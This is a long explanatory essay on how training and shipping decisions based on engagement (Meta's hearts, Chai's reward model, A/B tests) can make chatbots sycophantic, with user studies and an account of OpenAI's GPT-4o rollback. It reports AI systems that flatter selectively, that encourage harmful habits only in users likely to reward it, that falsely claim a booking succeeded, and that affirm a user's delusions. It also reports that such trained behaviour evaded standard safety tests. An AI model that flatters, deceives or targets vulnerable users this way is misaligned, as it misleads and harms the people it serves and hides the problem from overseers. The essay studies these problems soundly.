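### Hearts as a reward

Users' clicks give companies feedback on a model without having to pay raters. The fullest public account of training on these clicks is Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which used the heart that people can leave on a message from the Meta AI chatbot. The researchers chose the heart partly because it correlated with retention. New users who marked a 10-percentage-point higher share of messages with a heart had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up clicks was associated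 with 5% higher odds.

They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a message would get a heart. Then they trained three versions of a chatbot with the same weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights on hearts. They compared the versions in an A/B test with at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
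|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People leave hearts on only about one message in a thousand, so the 28% increase means fewer than three extra hearts per 10,000 messages. The change in the chatbot was easier to see, as it became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Safety scores fell somewhat.

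The team trained two versions of the model on the hearts people left on messages, a signal associated with retention. People tend to leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. As an unintended result, the version trained hardest on hearts started saying goodbye to people who hadn't finished. Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

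How much clicks influence a model depends largely on the weight developers give them. When developers decide to reward clicks, the model can learn behavior that earns them even if no developer wanted it. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, and it partly blamed the flattery on giving too much weight to feedback such as thumbs-up clicks.

### When flattery wins

In a hypothetical case, a model can give an honest answer or a flattering one, and developers score each answer on quality and on how much users like it. The weight given to each score can determine which answer rates higher overall.

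| Answer | Quality | User liking | Total if liking has 30% of the weight | Total if liking has 50% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.725 | 0.675 |
| Flattering | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.675 | 0.725 |

If *w* is the weight on liking, the honest answer's total is 0.8 − 0.25*w* and the flattering answer's is 0.6 + 0.25*w*. The totals are equal at *w* = 0.4, and above that the flattering answer scores higher. Raising the weight from 0.35 to 0.45 would therefore reverse which answer training favors, though a developer might think of it as a small adjustment.

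The weight at which flattery earns more reward than honesty also depends on the user. If a lonelier user's liking scores are 0.3 for the honest answer and 0.9 for the flattering one, flattery earns more at any weight above 25%. At a weight of 30%, a model earns the most reward by being honest with most people and flattering the lonely user, provided it can tell them apart.

Adding a better answer can raise the weight on liking at which flattery wins. If the model can also give an honest answer in a kinder tone, scoring 0.78 for quality and 0.75 for liking, flattery doesn't win with ordinary users until liking has about 64% of the weight.

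Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that models can learn to tell such users apart. They trained a small Llama model over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users asked for help with problems such as addiction. Only 2% of them would reward the chatbot for encouraging a harmful habit, but the model learned to encourage the habit in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice.

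In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip with a tool that always failed, and users couldn't see the failure. Although the chatbot had started with normal safety training, it learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to talk users out of the trip.

Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent this behavior. Adding standard safety data, even as 75% of the training material, did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests. When they used a second model to filter out bad conversations, the chatbot stopped making false claims about bookings but began discouraging people from booking. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not distinguish the trained model from the original.

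The simulated users rewarded harmful answers because the researchers had set them up to do so. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what training can do with such feedback, but not of how many real people would give it. Meta's work on hearts, published the following year, tested training on clicks from real users and found milder effects. But Meta broke down the results by topic, not by how vulnerable users were, so it could have missed a pattern confined to 2% of users.

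### Training on signs that users will return

Retention itself is hard to use as a reward because developers have to wait days or weeks to measure it, and when a user comes back after a month, developers can't easily tell which of several hundred messages was the reason. Han and colleagues warn that such long-term signals can be much harder to model than heart reactions.

The companion app Chai used early signs of interest to choose its chatbot's replies. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a reward model trained on 50 million partial conversations, labeled by users' behavior. A message counted as engaging if the user kept chatting afterward, didn't press the button for a new reply, or both. The chatbot drafted four replies to each user message and sent the one the model predicted would be most engaging.

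The company compared the three kinds of label in a 30-day A/B test on new users. The table gives the changes relative to a chatbot with no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Average conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. Avoiding replies that users rejected was about twice as effective at bringing users back as prolonging the chat. At least some of that retention probably came from making the product better, since people press the button for a new reply when they don't like the one they have. Irvine and colleagues don't report what the winning replies had in common, so we can't tell from their results whether the chatbot also became more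 flattering or clingy.

Chai's method left the chatbot's parameters unchanged, which limited how much the scoring could change its replies. If 1% of a chatbot's drafts declare affection for the user, and such a draft always gets the highest score, a system that sends the best of four drafts will send one about 4% of the time. Drafting more replies strengthens the effect but costs more and takes longer, and Chai found that each extra second of delay shortened conversations by about 3%.

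The limit disappears if developers retrain the chatbot to imitate the replies it sent and then repeat the process. In the same invented case, the share of affectionate replies would rise from 4% to 15% in the second round, 47% in the third and 92% in the fourth. Irvine and colleagues planned a similar loop, in which new conversations would keep improving both the chatbot and the reward model.

Developers who use this kind of training intend people to use the product more. Irvine and colleagues call engagement and entertainment the critical property to optimize in a social chatbot. But developers don't have to intend, or even know about, the chatbot behavior that increases use.

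### Choosing which version ships

An A/B test shows which of two finished versions of a model did better, but it doesn't train either one. The pressure on the model's behavior comes from the company's rule for acting on the result. If the company ships whichever version brings more people back, it selects for any trait that brings people back, including traits that nobody measured or thought about.

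Each test exerts little pressure, because it leads to a single decision about a whole version, while a reward model can score millions of answers during one training run. But the effects of many tests add up. Suppose a company tries 50 updates in a year, all for reasons unrelated to flattery. By chance, half make the chatbot slightly more flattering and half make it slightly less so. If 60% of the more flattering updates pass the retention test and 40% of the others do, the company ships 15 that increase flattery and 10 that reduce it. The chatbot ends the year five small steps more flattering. If flattery drove users away, the same tests would gradually reduce it.

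A/B tests are also quite crude. Even with a million prompts for each version, Meta's estimate of a 9.7% increase in hearts had an error range of about 1% to 19%. A company with fewer users would have trouble detecting an effect that size. An average can also hide what happens to a small group. If an update harms 2% of users in a way that makes them come back more often, the overall retention figure improves.

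Companies can apply the same kind of filter before any user sees a new version. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the average score from the reward model for hearts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts during live tests. Han and colleagues suggest using the score to block releases that would get fewer hearts, alongside checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. They warn that using the score alone would mostly reward a positive tone.

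This route requires the least intent of the four. An engineer can fix how a chatbot handles dates, see that retention has gone up, and ship the update without learning that the chatbot has also become more flattering.

### Competing for a simulated audience

El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) is the experiment that most directly connects pursuing an audience with dishonesty. They trained two small open models, one Qwen and one Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two versions, and an audience of 20 characters played by GPT-4o mini picked a favorite. The simpler of two training methods taught the model to imitate the winners, and the other also taught it to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the trained models' messages for problems such as invented facts.

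On social media, the Qwen model trained with comments beat its original version in 57.5% of contests. The share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Both models' election messages contained more populist rhetoric and disinformation, despite instructions to stay truthful.

On social media, by contrast, the Llama model's posts became more popular with the audience under both training methods, while disinformation fell by 15% under one and 29% under the other. Llama had started with disinformation in 7.8% of its posts, far more than Qwen, so the rate had more room to fall. But the result still means that winning an audience doesn't always require less honesty.

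Some of the other figures are less dramatic than they sound. The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the training method that produced that gain raised deception by 5.7%, and the 14% came from a different method. The share of Qwen's sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose by 57%, but only from 0.9% to 1.4%. Qwen's pitches hardly sold any better, so success with the audience is a poor explanation for the increase.

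The results also depend on the simulated audience. When El and Zou replaced the characters' biographies with demographic details such as age and income, populism and misleading sales pitches still increased, but election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly. The one test with real people covered only sales pitches by the Llama model. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, close to the result with simulated buyers. This supports the claim that the training made pitches more persuasive, but the participants never had to use a product that differed from its description. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalize fabrications.

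Despite the paper's name, the training doesn't require a rival company, because both messages in each contest come from the same model. A monopolist that trained on its audience's approval would face the same pressure. The experiment is better evidence about the effects of rewarding approval than about the coordination failures Scott Alexander had in mind.

### Flattery without an engagement target

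Usage metrics can produce sycophancy, but so can other things, some of which operate before any preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. Their three tests covered giving up a correct answer under pressure, agreeing with a user's opinions, and offering too much validation in personal advice.

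Most of the models' sycophancy was present after they had learned from examples of good answers, before they were trained on preferences. Their sycophancy scores at that point were at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of training data may matter more than users' preferences.

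Preferences could still have had an indirect effect. Larger commercial models that had gone through preference training wrote many of the example answers, so a small model could pick up sycophancy by imitating them. One of the three models, OLMo 3, ended up siding with the user's opinion 93.5% of the time on a test where 50% would be neutral. Its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, is a nonprofit, so a desire to keep subscribers is unlikely to explain the result.

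*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) offers a different explanation, in which sycophancy is a good strategy even though agreement earns no reward. In its mathematical model, a company advertises how reliable its AI is on some tasks. A user with a question on another subject doesn't know whether the AI is equally reliable there, and the company wants the AI's answer to convince her that it is.

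Say the user expects the answer to be 10, and the AI finds evidence that points to 20. An AI as reliable as advertised can trust its evidence, so it might answer 18. A less reliable AI should give its evidence less weight, and its honest answer might be 15. An answer further from what the user expected is therefore a sign of reliability. If the user never checks, the less reliable AI's best policy is to exaggerate, to about 16.3 in this example. If she checks every answer with the same probability, the best policy exaggerates less but never becomes fully honest.

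People may well check more often when an answer surprises them, so an AI can make a check less likely by staying near what the user already believes. A check tends to hurt the weaker AI, because the truth usually lies further from its answers. If the user checks surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones, every optimal policy gives at least some answers that are closer to the user's belief than the AI's own best estimate is, which Cheng and Reshidi define as sycophancy.

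The result is a proof about an idealized company and user, not a finding about a real chatbot, and it takes the user's checking habits as given. It yields a testable prediction that sycophancy should vary by subject and disappear as the AI's reliability on a subject approaches what the company advertises. The theory also suggests that users could reduce sycophancy by checking agreeable answers as often as surprising ones, though they might then get exaggeration instead.

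Each of these explanations makes sycophancy weaker evidence of profit-seeking, but for different reasons. If ordinary training causes sycophancy, it will be common whatever a company's motive. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of companies that mainly want profit would produce a sycophantic model, and so would 80% of companies that mainly want to be first. Someone who thought the two motives equally likely before seeing the sycophancy should then raise the chance that the company mainly wants profit from 50% to only about 53%.

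Cheng and Reshidi argue that a chatbot can become sycophantic without an engagement target, but their explanation still involves a commercial motive. The company in their argument wants to look reliable because users leave an assistant they judge to be worse than advertised. So a company that removed every click and return visit from its training data could still have a business reason to make its chatbot agree with people. Neither flattery nor the lack of an engagement target is enough to establish whether a company is seeking profit.

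By the same arithmetic, a company's decisions can reveal more about its motive. Suppose 60% of profit-seeking companies would raise the weight on clicks after learning that doing so made answers less helpful, compared with 20% of companies racing to be first. Seeing a company do this should raise the estimated chance that its motive is profit from 50% to 75%. Meta's team found that putting more weight on hearts made answers less helpful, and judged that the version with the lower weight had a healthier balance. The team's paper lists retention among the signals to explore next.

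## Do people come back to a chatbot that flatters them?

A company gains very little from flattery if users enjoy it but switch to a rival within a few months. Researchers measure three different things: *stated preference*, which is what people say they like or intend to do; *short-term return*, which is whether they use the product again over the following days or weeks; and *long-term retention*, which is whether they are still using it months later. Most of the public evidence concerns stated preference, but a subscription business depends mainly on long-term retention.

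### What people say after one conversation

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first checked how often chatbots side with their users. On average, 11 leading models endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't.

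After the live chat, people who had talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. Yet they rated the chatbot's answers as better, trusted it more, and said they were more likely to return with similar questions, by 0.61 points, or 13%.

In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, the researchers also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. Warmth did not significantly change the rating of how likely people were to return, whereas agreement raised it by 0.83 points. By this measure, a company that wanted return visits would gain more from a chatbot that takes the user's side than from one that sounds warm.

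Cheng and colleagues asked people after a single exchange what they would do, and did not count return visits, although the paper's title uses the word "dependence". They also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because people tended to read "neutral" replies as approval. The 13% gap is therefore between a chatbot that supports its user and one that criticizes its user, and few companies would consider selling the critical one.

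In an experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart (2026), published in *Computers in Human Behavior*, 438 people each chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their view, one challenged it, and one was a popular model with its usual settings. According to Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, people who got the validating chatbot found it more appealing, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. People who got the challenging one felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer and more developed replies. The popular model had about the same effects as the validating chatbot.

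People were less keen to reuse the chatbot they felt they had learned more from, which gives some reason to doubt that users will reward the more useful product. However, Lee gives only the direction of these differences, not their size, and feeling that one has learned something is different from making a better decision.

### Choosing between chatbots

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 participants each described a personal situation and talked briefly about it with three unlabeled chatbots, all built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One affirmed the user's views, another set out several perspectives without taking sides, and the third questioned the user's reasoning. When asked which they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the one that affirmed their views, compared with the third expected if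 people had picked at random.

People who chose the flattering chatbot were more likely than the others to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. A separate experiment with 391 people found the same pattern. The flattering chatbot scored 0.54 standard deviations higher than the neutral one on emotional support and 0.73 higher on making people feel valued, but about the same on practical advice and new perspectives. A company could presumably still build a business on the 45% who preferred a neutral or challenging chatbot.

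The choice was hypothetical, since nobody had to go on talking to the chatbot they picked. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment on practical decisions, participants said after each conversation whether a later one should use the same chatbot or a different one. These answers had a small consequence, because participants knew that the researchers would carry out one such choice for 1% of them. On average, 65% of the answers were for the same chatbot.

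The share of participants who wanted the same chatbot again fell by only 1.5 percentage points when the chatbot was more sycophantic, and the statistical evidence for this drop is weak. Replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 raised that share by 5.6 points. Participants also rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable, by 0.07 and 0.03 points on a five-point scale. They asked for AI help more often on problems with a correct answer and less often on moral ones. In this setting, people seem to have wanted a chatbot again mostly because it was useful.

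These experiments appear to disagree, but they compared flattery with different things.

| Study | What people discussed | Alternative to the flattering chatbot | Which people preferred to use again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Personal conflicts | One that disapproved | Flattering, by 0.61 points out of 7 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Personal situations | One neutral, one challenging | Flattering, chosen by 54.6% |
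| Hall and Hart | Relationship problems | One with ordinary settings | Not clearly either |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Money, policy, forecasts and similar decisions | One with ordinary settings | Ordinary, by 1.5 percentage points |

Together, the results suggest that people prefer a chatbot that agrees with them, but that this preference levels off at roughly the amount of agreement ordinary chatbots already give. A company that believed this would have a reason not to make its chatbot blunter, and little reason to make it more flattering. Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that market forces are unlikely to reduce the harm from sycophancy is therefore compatible with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that market forces are not increasing it.

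The subject of the conversation could also explain part of the difference, and personal conversations are common. In a Korean government survey that Lee cites, 44.1% of 1,019 recent users of generative AI had used it for mental health or counseling. Nobody seems to have run an experiment that offers the same people ordinary and extra-flattering chatbots for both kinds of problem.

### Three weeks with the same chatbot

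Ibrahim and colleagues also ran the longest experiment that assigned people to more or less flattery. They randomly gave 1,364 people in the United States a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. The researchers chose topics in which the user had done or was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, so that automatic approval could do harm.

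By the end of the study, people with the flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than for people with the neutral chatbot. People with the flattering chatbot also felt increasingly understood by it over the weeks, even though it didn't remember earlier conversations.

The people given the flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, though they spent no less time with other people. Because the chatbots were assigned at random, flattery is a credible cause of these differences, but they are small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one with the flattering chatbot would be less satisfied about 56% of the time.

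Participants' growing sense of being understood is the best evidence in this experiment that flattery might build a habit. Almost all the other evidence about whether they would return is what they said they were inclined to do. The researchers offered a $10 bonus for finishing all 12 sessions, and 84.3% of those with a chatbot finished. Dropout did not differ significantly between the three chatbots. Because everyone was offered the same bonus, this is weak evidence that flattery has no effect on return, and it does not support the claim that flattery has one. A few weeks of optional, unpaid access at the end would have been much more informative.

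In a shorter experiment in the same series, 592 people had one conversation about a personal problem, then said how they expected a talk about it with a friend, partner or relative to go. Those who had used the flattering chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make themselves understood. They also felt more strongly, by 0.26 standard deviations, that they had already talked about the problem enough. Someone who feels finished with a problem has less reason to call a friend about it or reopen the chat, which is a complication for companies that want users to return.

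### Heavy use and its company

In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published joint research on ChatGPT that included a slightly longer trial, in which 981 people used the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. One half of the project, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used automatic classifiers on more than three million conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users.

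The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. The effects were small and mixed. People assigned to personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Voice at first looked better than text for loneliness and dependence, but its advantage shrank among heavy ChatGPT users.

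The more alarming finding concerned daily use, which the researchers had not randomized. Participants who chose to use ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier, socialized less with other people, and showed more signs of dependence and problematic use. The survey found a similar link between very heavy use and dependence. But lonely people may turn to a chatbot more, and a divorce or a move to a new city could cause both the loneliness and the long conversations. To find out whether heavy use causes the harm, researchers would have to assign some people to use ChatGPT more and others less.

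We can learn even less from the trial about whether flattery keeps people using a chatbot, because the researchers didn't vary how much the chatbot agreed with its users. A chatbot with an expressive voice can still tell users things they don't want to hear. And since all participants had to use ChatGPT daily, the trial could not show who would have come back without being asked.

Ibrahim and colleagues did vary flattery. After three weeks, the flattering chatbot had made no difference to people's emotional well-being compared with the neutral or challenging one. A company that tracked only its users' mood would therefore have seen no sign of benefit or harm.

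### People who notice

If users can tell when a chatbot is flattering them, some of them should lose trust in it and leave. Dan Jurafsky, the senior author of Cheng and colleagues' paper, told Stanford University (2026) that users "are aware that models behave in sycophantic and flattering ways". But people who know this may still not notice when a chatbot flatters them. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair". *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three other experiments in which people considered sycophantic chatbots unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased.

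Flattery puts some people off. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from ChatGPT's main Reddit forum in the second half of 2025. Some users tested for flattery by proposing deliberately bad business ideas to see whether ChatGPT would object, while others pretended to be a different person or put the same question to Claude or Gemini. One user complained of screaming inside after every response because each began with praise.

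By a count based on word lists, about 9.5% of the discussion expressed serious concern about sycophancy. That share can't be applied to ChatGPT's users as a whole, because the researchers had searched for posts on the subject. Complaining also doesn't show that a user left, and people who post about ChatGPT every week are probably still using it. The Reddit users who said in 2026 that they had given up ChatGPT over its teasers are better evidence that people leave, but nobody knows how many there were or whether they stayed away.

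Some users who disliked the flattery tried to reduce it with custom instructions, which can work, at least on simulated users. Lee describes a test of eight models in 1,280 conversations with simulated users who held delusions. An instruction not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user cut the number of replies affirming the delusion by 73.8%. Such instructions are convenient for a company because it can leave the default agreeable for the majority and still keep customers who want something blunter.

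Noshin and colleagues also found that some users wanted the affirmation, especially those dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation. These users may keep using a chatbot even after noticing that it always takes their side.

Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, followed such users for longer than any of the experiments did. Over six months, they interviewed 18 people in the United States who used general-purpose chatbots at least weekly for emotional support. Eight of them also kept a diary for four weeks, and eight gave a final interview. Many worried about dependence, privacy or hearing only their own side of things. Some set limits or stopped, but recognizing a problem rarely led people to give up the chatbot.

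Participants often came back because they had few alternatives. One could not afford $200 for therapy, or even the reduced rate that an online service had offered. Others didn't want to burden their friends. Flattery may have made the chatbot pleasant to use, but these people might well have stayed with a franker one.

The study can't show how common leaving is. Vecchione and colleagues recruited active users, so they did not interview anyone who had tried a chatbot for emotional support, found it insincere and quit. But the study does show how a retention figure can include worried users who have no therapist.

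### From weeks to months

Small differences in how many people leave each week add up over a year, and those differences can change. In an invented example, two companies each sign up 1,000 users. The first has an ordinary chatbot and keeps 90% of its remaining users each week. The second has a flattering chatbot and keeps 93% a week for the first four weeks, then only 88% as users begin to tire of the praise.

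| Users remaining | Ordinary chatbot | Flattering chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| After 4 weeks | 656 | 748 |
| After 10 weeks | 349 | 347 |
| After 26 weeks | 65 | 45 |

The flattering chatbot would finish a month-long test 92 users ahead, but a company that acted on the result would have fewer users than its rival by the summer. The advantage could instead widen after the first month if people come to rely on a chatbot that understands them, as the rising scores in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial might suggest. One-off conversations cannot show which would happen, and three weeks is probably too short as well.

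Longer conversations don't guarantee that people will come back either, as the companion app Chai found in its 30-day test. Some companion apps use farewell messages to persuade people to stay, but a message that keeps someone for another ten minutes may do nothing to bring them back next week.

Chai's test is one of the few public experiments that measured whether users came back, but it didn't isolate the effect of flattery. Meta found only a correlation between heart reactions and return in the second week, and people who already like a product will probably both click more hearts and come back.

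The commercial argument depends most on whether flattery keeps people using a chatbot, and the public evidence has a gap there. Randomized experiments on flattery record what people say they would do, and a few commercial tests record what people did after changes other than flattery. There appears to be no public study that randomly gives people a more or less flattering chatbot, lets them leave whenever they like, and counts who is still using it six months later. AI companies are much better placed to run one. When OpenAI tested its flattering GPT-4o update, for example, it could have kept a comparison group on the older version for as long as it wished.

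## What happened with GPT-4o?

GPT-4o was the model most people used in ChatGPT for more than a year, until August 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to it that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Because OpenAI explained itself publicly and many of its employees later talked to reporters, the case shows unusually clearly what an AI company does when its usage figures conflict with its own testers' judgments.

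OpenAI published a short explanation in the week of the withdrawal and a longer one on May 2. The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. The anonymous employees are the only source for several of the most important facts.

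### Training on users' choices

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the Times that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience-measurement firm to track how often people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month. Turley called this "controversial at the time", because OpenAI's researchers were used to judging their work by how impressive it was. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure at the company.

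OpenAI also began to train on users' choices. ChatGPT sometimes shows a person two answers and asks which is better. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on millions of these choices, using a method called LUPO, according to the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025). The model gained little on internal tests of reasoning, but daily active users rose a lot. One person who had worked on the model called the increase "not a small, statistically significant bump, but like a 'wow' bump".

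If this is accurate, it is one of the rare cases where a leading AI company found a method that brought in many users but added little reasoning ability. Such a method is worth far more to a company that measures success by user numbers than to one that measures it by test scores. The method also replaced professional raters with users as the judges of answers. A company can tell raters to check facts and ignore compliments, whereas users pick the answer they like.

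The Journal's report warrants caution because its sources are unnamed and OpenAI has not published the figures. Reasoning tests also miss much of what makes an assistant useful, such as clear writing. In the same period, in March 2025, OpenAI gave GPT-4o the ability to make images, and many people turned their photographs into scenes in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a history of the model by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said ChatGPT gained a million users in one hour. If OpenAI's dashboards compared usage before and after the new training, rather than in an A/B test, some of the usage behind the "wow" may have come from image generation.

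### The version called HH

For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o, each in a slightly different way. They kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried those on a sample of users. The version that did best was called HH internally. OpenAI and the Times agree on the outline of what followed, but the Times's sources add details OpenAI left out.

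| Subject | OpenAI's published account | What the Times reported | The Times's source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/B test | Users who tried the update seemed to like it | Users also came back daily more often | Four employees |
| Testers' view | Some felt the model was slightly off | HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validate users | A member of the team that tested it |
| Sycophancy | Nobody explicitly flagged it in hands-on testing | Staff set up a Slack channel to discuss it | Three employees |
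| Version restored | Its responses were more balanced | It was sycophantic too | A public post by Altman |

The testers belonged to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. They ran what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which people who know the company's rules for its models talk to a new version and judge how it behaves. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that some of these experts were more concerned about the change in tone and style than about sycophancy. According to the Times's sources, the team had identified sycophancy as the problem and was discussing it with colleagues.

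Both accounts could be literally true if the Slack discussion was not part of the formal tests. But they imply different things about what OpenAI knew. The company describes overriding a vague unease, whereas its employees describe it overriding a correct diagnosis. Launching despite a correct diagnosis would reveal much more about its priorities.

OpenAI wrote that it had to decide whether its testers' subjective impressions were reason enough to hold back a GPT-4o update that had good test results. It said it launched the update "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and later called this the wrong decision. The programmer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the testers' impressions.

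The report that users came back to HH more often is also rare evidence about actual return visits, but it is hard to interpret. HH differed from its predecessor in several ways, including its use of memory and fresher information, either of which could make people return. OpenAI has not said how much more often users returned or how long the test ran.

### Why no test stopped the launch

According to OpenAI, the update added a reward signal to training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this signal and the other changes together weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company did not explain what the primary signal measured.

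Adding a new reward signal can weaken an existing one. If a model's total reward is a weighted average, any weight given to the new signal comes from the others. For example, if the primary signal has 80% of the weight and developers add a signal that takes a quarter of the total, the primary signal's share falls to 60%. The model then loses less reward for any behavior the primary signal had been restraining.

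OpenAI added that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have made the model more flattering. Suppose that under the old reward, an honest answer scores 0.10 more than a flattering one, and that each of three changes raises the flattering answer's relative score by 0.04. An engineer who tests any one change alone finds the honest answer still ahead by 0.06. With all three, the flattering answer is ahead by 0.02, so training pushes the model toward it.

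OpenAI called this an "early assessment". The Times gave a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had put too much weight on exchanges users liked. The two explanations are compatible, but OpenAI's allows for a larger role for the other changes. For instance, OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

None of the tests OpenAI ran before a launch measured sycophancy, although its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, already discouraged it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, such as someone seeking help with an attack. OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. It used its tests for deception and made-up facts mainly to track progress.

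OpenAI could have had a test for sycophancy. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and Sharma and colleagues had found sycophancy in OpenAI's models in 2023. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not made that research part of its launch process.

The A/B test could not fill the gap, because a model does well on such a test when users enjoy its flattery. The vibe check was the only remaining safeguard likely to reveal the problem, and the people who ran it had no power to stop a launch.

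### The rollback and the return to GG

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Altman announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Complaints started right away. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes one of the more worrying exchanges, in which a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to hear radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking so clearly.

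OpenAI watched usage and feedback for two days and by Sunday had decided that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That aim is sensible, but the obvious proxy for long-term satisfaction is whether people keep coming back, and HH had done well on daily return. A company that replaced thumbs-up clicks with return visits as its measure could reward the same behavior.

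The restored version, called GG internally, dated from late March. GG was one of the updates Altman meant when he wrote on X that "the last couple of" them had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". According to the Times, OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. So OpenAI accepted a model it knew was flattering, at least partly for its capabilities. A company racing to build the strongest system would have done the same, and so would one that simply wanted a better product.

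The rollback therefore left the milder form of the problem in place for hundreds of millions of people. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times story from August 2025, describes one of them. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, asked ChatGPT about pi on May 6, a week after the rollback. Over the next three weeks he spent 300 hours talking to it, or about 14 hours a day, and came to believe he had discovered mathematics that could bring down the internet. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time ChatGPT assured him it was all real.

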